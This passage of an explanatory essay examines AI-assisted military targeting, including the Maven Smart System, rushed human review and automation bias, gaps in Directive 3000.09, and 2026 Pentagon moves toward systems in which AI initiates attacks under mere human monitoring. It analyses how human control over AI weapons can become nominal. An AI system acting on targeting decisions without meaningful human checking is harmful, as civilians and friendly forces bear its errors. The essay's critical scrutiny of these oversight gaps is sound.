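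One member of the Maven team wrote that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 would still be alive if opposition at Google, which had worked on Maven, had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. The strike did not involve Maven, and nobody can know what the software would have detected. He could be right, but the Barisha case shows that detecting more does not always lead to a better decision.

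Even a real improvement in accuracy can increase the total number of mistakes, because

wrong strikes = number of strikes × share of strikes that are wrong

Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes and 4 percent hit the wrong target. If AI halves that share but lets the force make 3,000 strikes, wrong strikes rise from 40 to 60. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the extra strikes achieve, including how many of the force's own soldiers they save. To judge this, a commander needs to know both the number of strikes and the share that hit the wrong target, but armed forces have published far more about the first than the second.

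The number of targets also limits how carefully people can check each one. Whitworth said Maven could handle 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If the team of 20 had to review them all, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This is a rough illustration, since the two figures come from separate statements and Maven also dismisses targets. But 72 seconds is far less time than a reviewer would need to find old satellite pictures, compare them with new ones and search for a school.

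Some users already seem to check the algorithm's suggestions very quickly. Manson quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This could be automation bias, or the officer may have been confirming obvious tanks that needed only a glance. To find out, testers would have to insert known mistakes among the suggestions and count how many the officer accepted.

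### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", so the required level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

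The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The directive requires realistic testing of both kinds, and designers must reduce the risk of unintended attacks, which would include friendly fire.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. One exception covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exception appears to include weapons such as Patriot in its automatic mode, which shot down the American F/A-18 in 2003. Exempt systems must still meet the testing requirements.

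Advisory software mostly doesn't need to go through the special approval process. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows software to find, identify and rank possible targets, as long as an operator chooses which to attack. A separate program that doesn't fire anything, such as the Maven Smart System, is arguably not a weapon at all. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's choice, and doesn't distinguish between accepting a suggestion in a second and investigating it for an hour first.

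This is a serious gap if the software in effect determines what people attack. Closing it would be difficult because a rule that covered every program that influences targeting might also cover maps, databases and translation software. Regulators could instead apply stricter tests to programs that propose specific targets, because a wrong suggestion can lead directly to an attack.

### Attempts to change the rules in 2026

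In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a chapter on future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a person initiates them. According to the chapter, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

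The same document warns commanders against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds them responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing the present, while the chapter is about the future, so the two do not strictly conflict. But if a person only monitors a system that starts attacks by itself, the most important safeguard is having enough time to intervene, as it was for the Patriot crews.

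A presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have made a revised directive public by early December. The 2023 version therefore seems to remain in force.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was expanding its use of the technology. In March it had made the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a long-term status meant to secure its funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. It objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Aviation authorities can ground an aircraft type after a crash, and a similar rule for targeting software could keep an error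 from being repeated. A pause would be most dangerous during a battle, when troops might depend on the software for protection.

On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to all the armed services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* describes it as part of a shift from expensive weapons to cheap autonomous ones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces quickly and cheaply. Large numbers of cheap drones would make identification more important, because friendly troops might shoot at the drones or be attacked by them.

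Some companies and campaigners wanted firmer limits. Anthropic, whose Claude models the military used in Maven during the Iran war, insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. In the dispute that followed, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Hehir counts 130 governments at the United Nations in favour of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But the definition under discussion there covers only systems that both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny, so a treaty based on it would leave out Maven.

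Witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-assisted decisions under human control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Their warning fits the Patriot shootdown of the British Tornado and the accounts of Lavender, in which people could reject the machine's output but reportedly did little to check it.

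US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported in November. No written statement released after the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi included the agreement, so it is unclear what either country would have to do. If involvement means only that a person approves each attack, the commander at Barisha and the officers who spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender would already have complied. A useful agreement would also have to specify what the person must check, and what information and how much time they must have.
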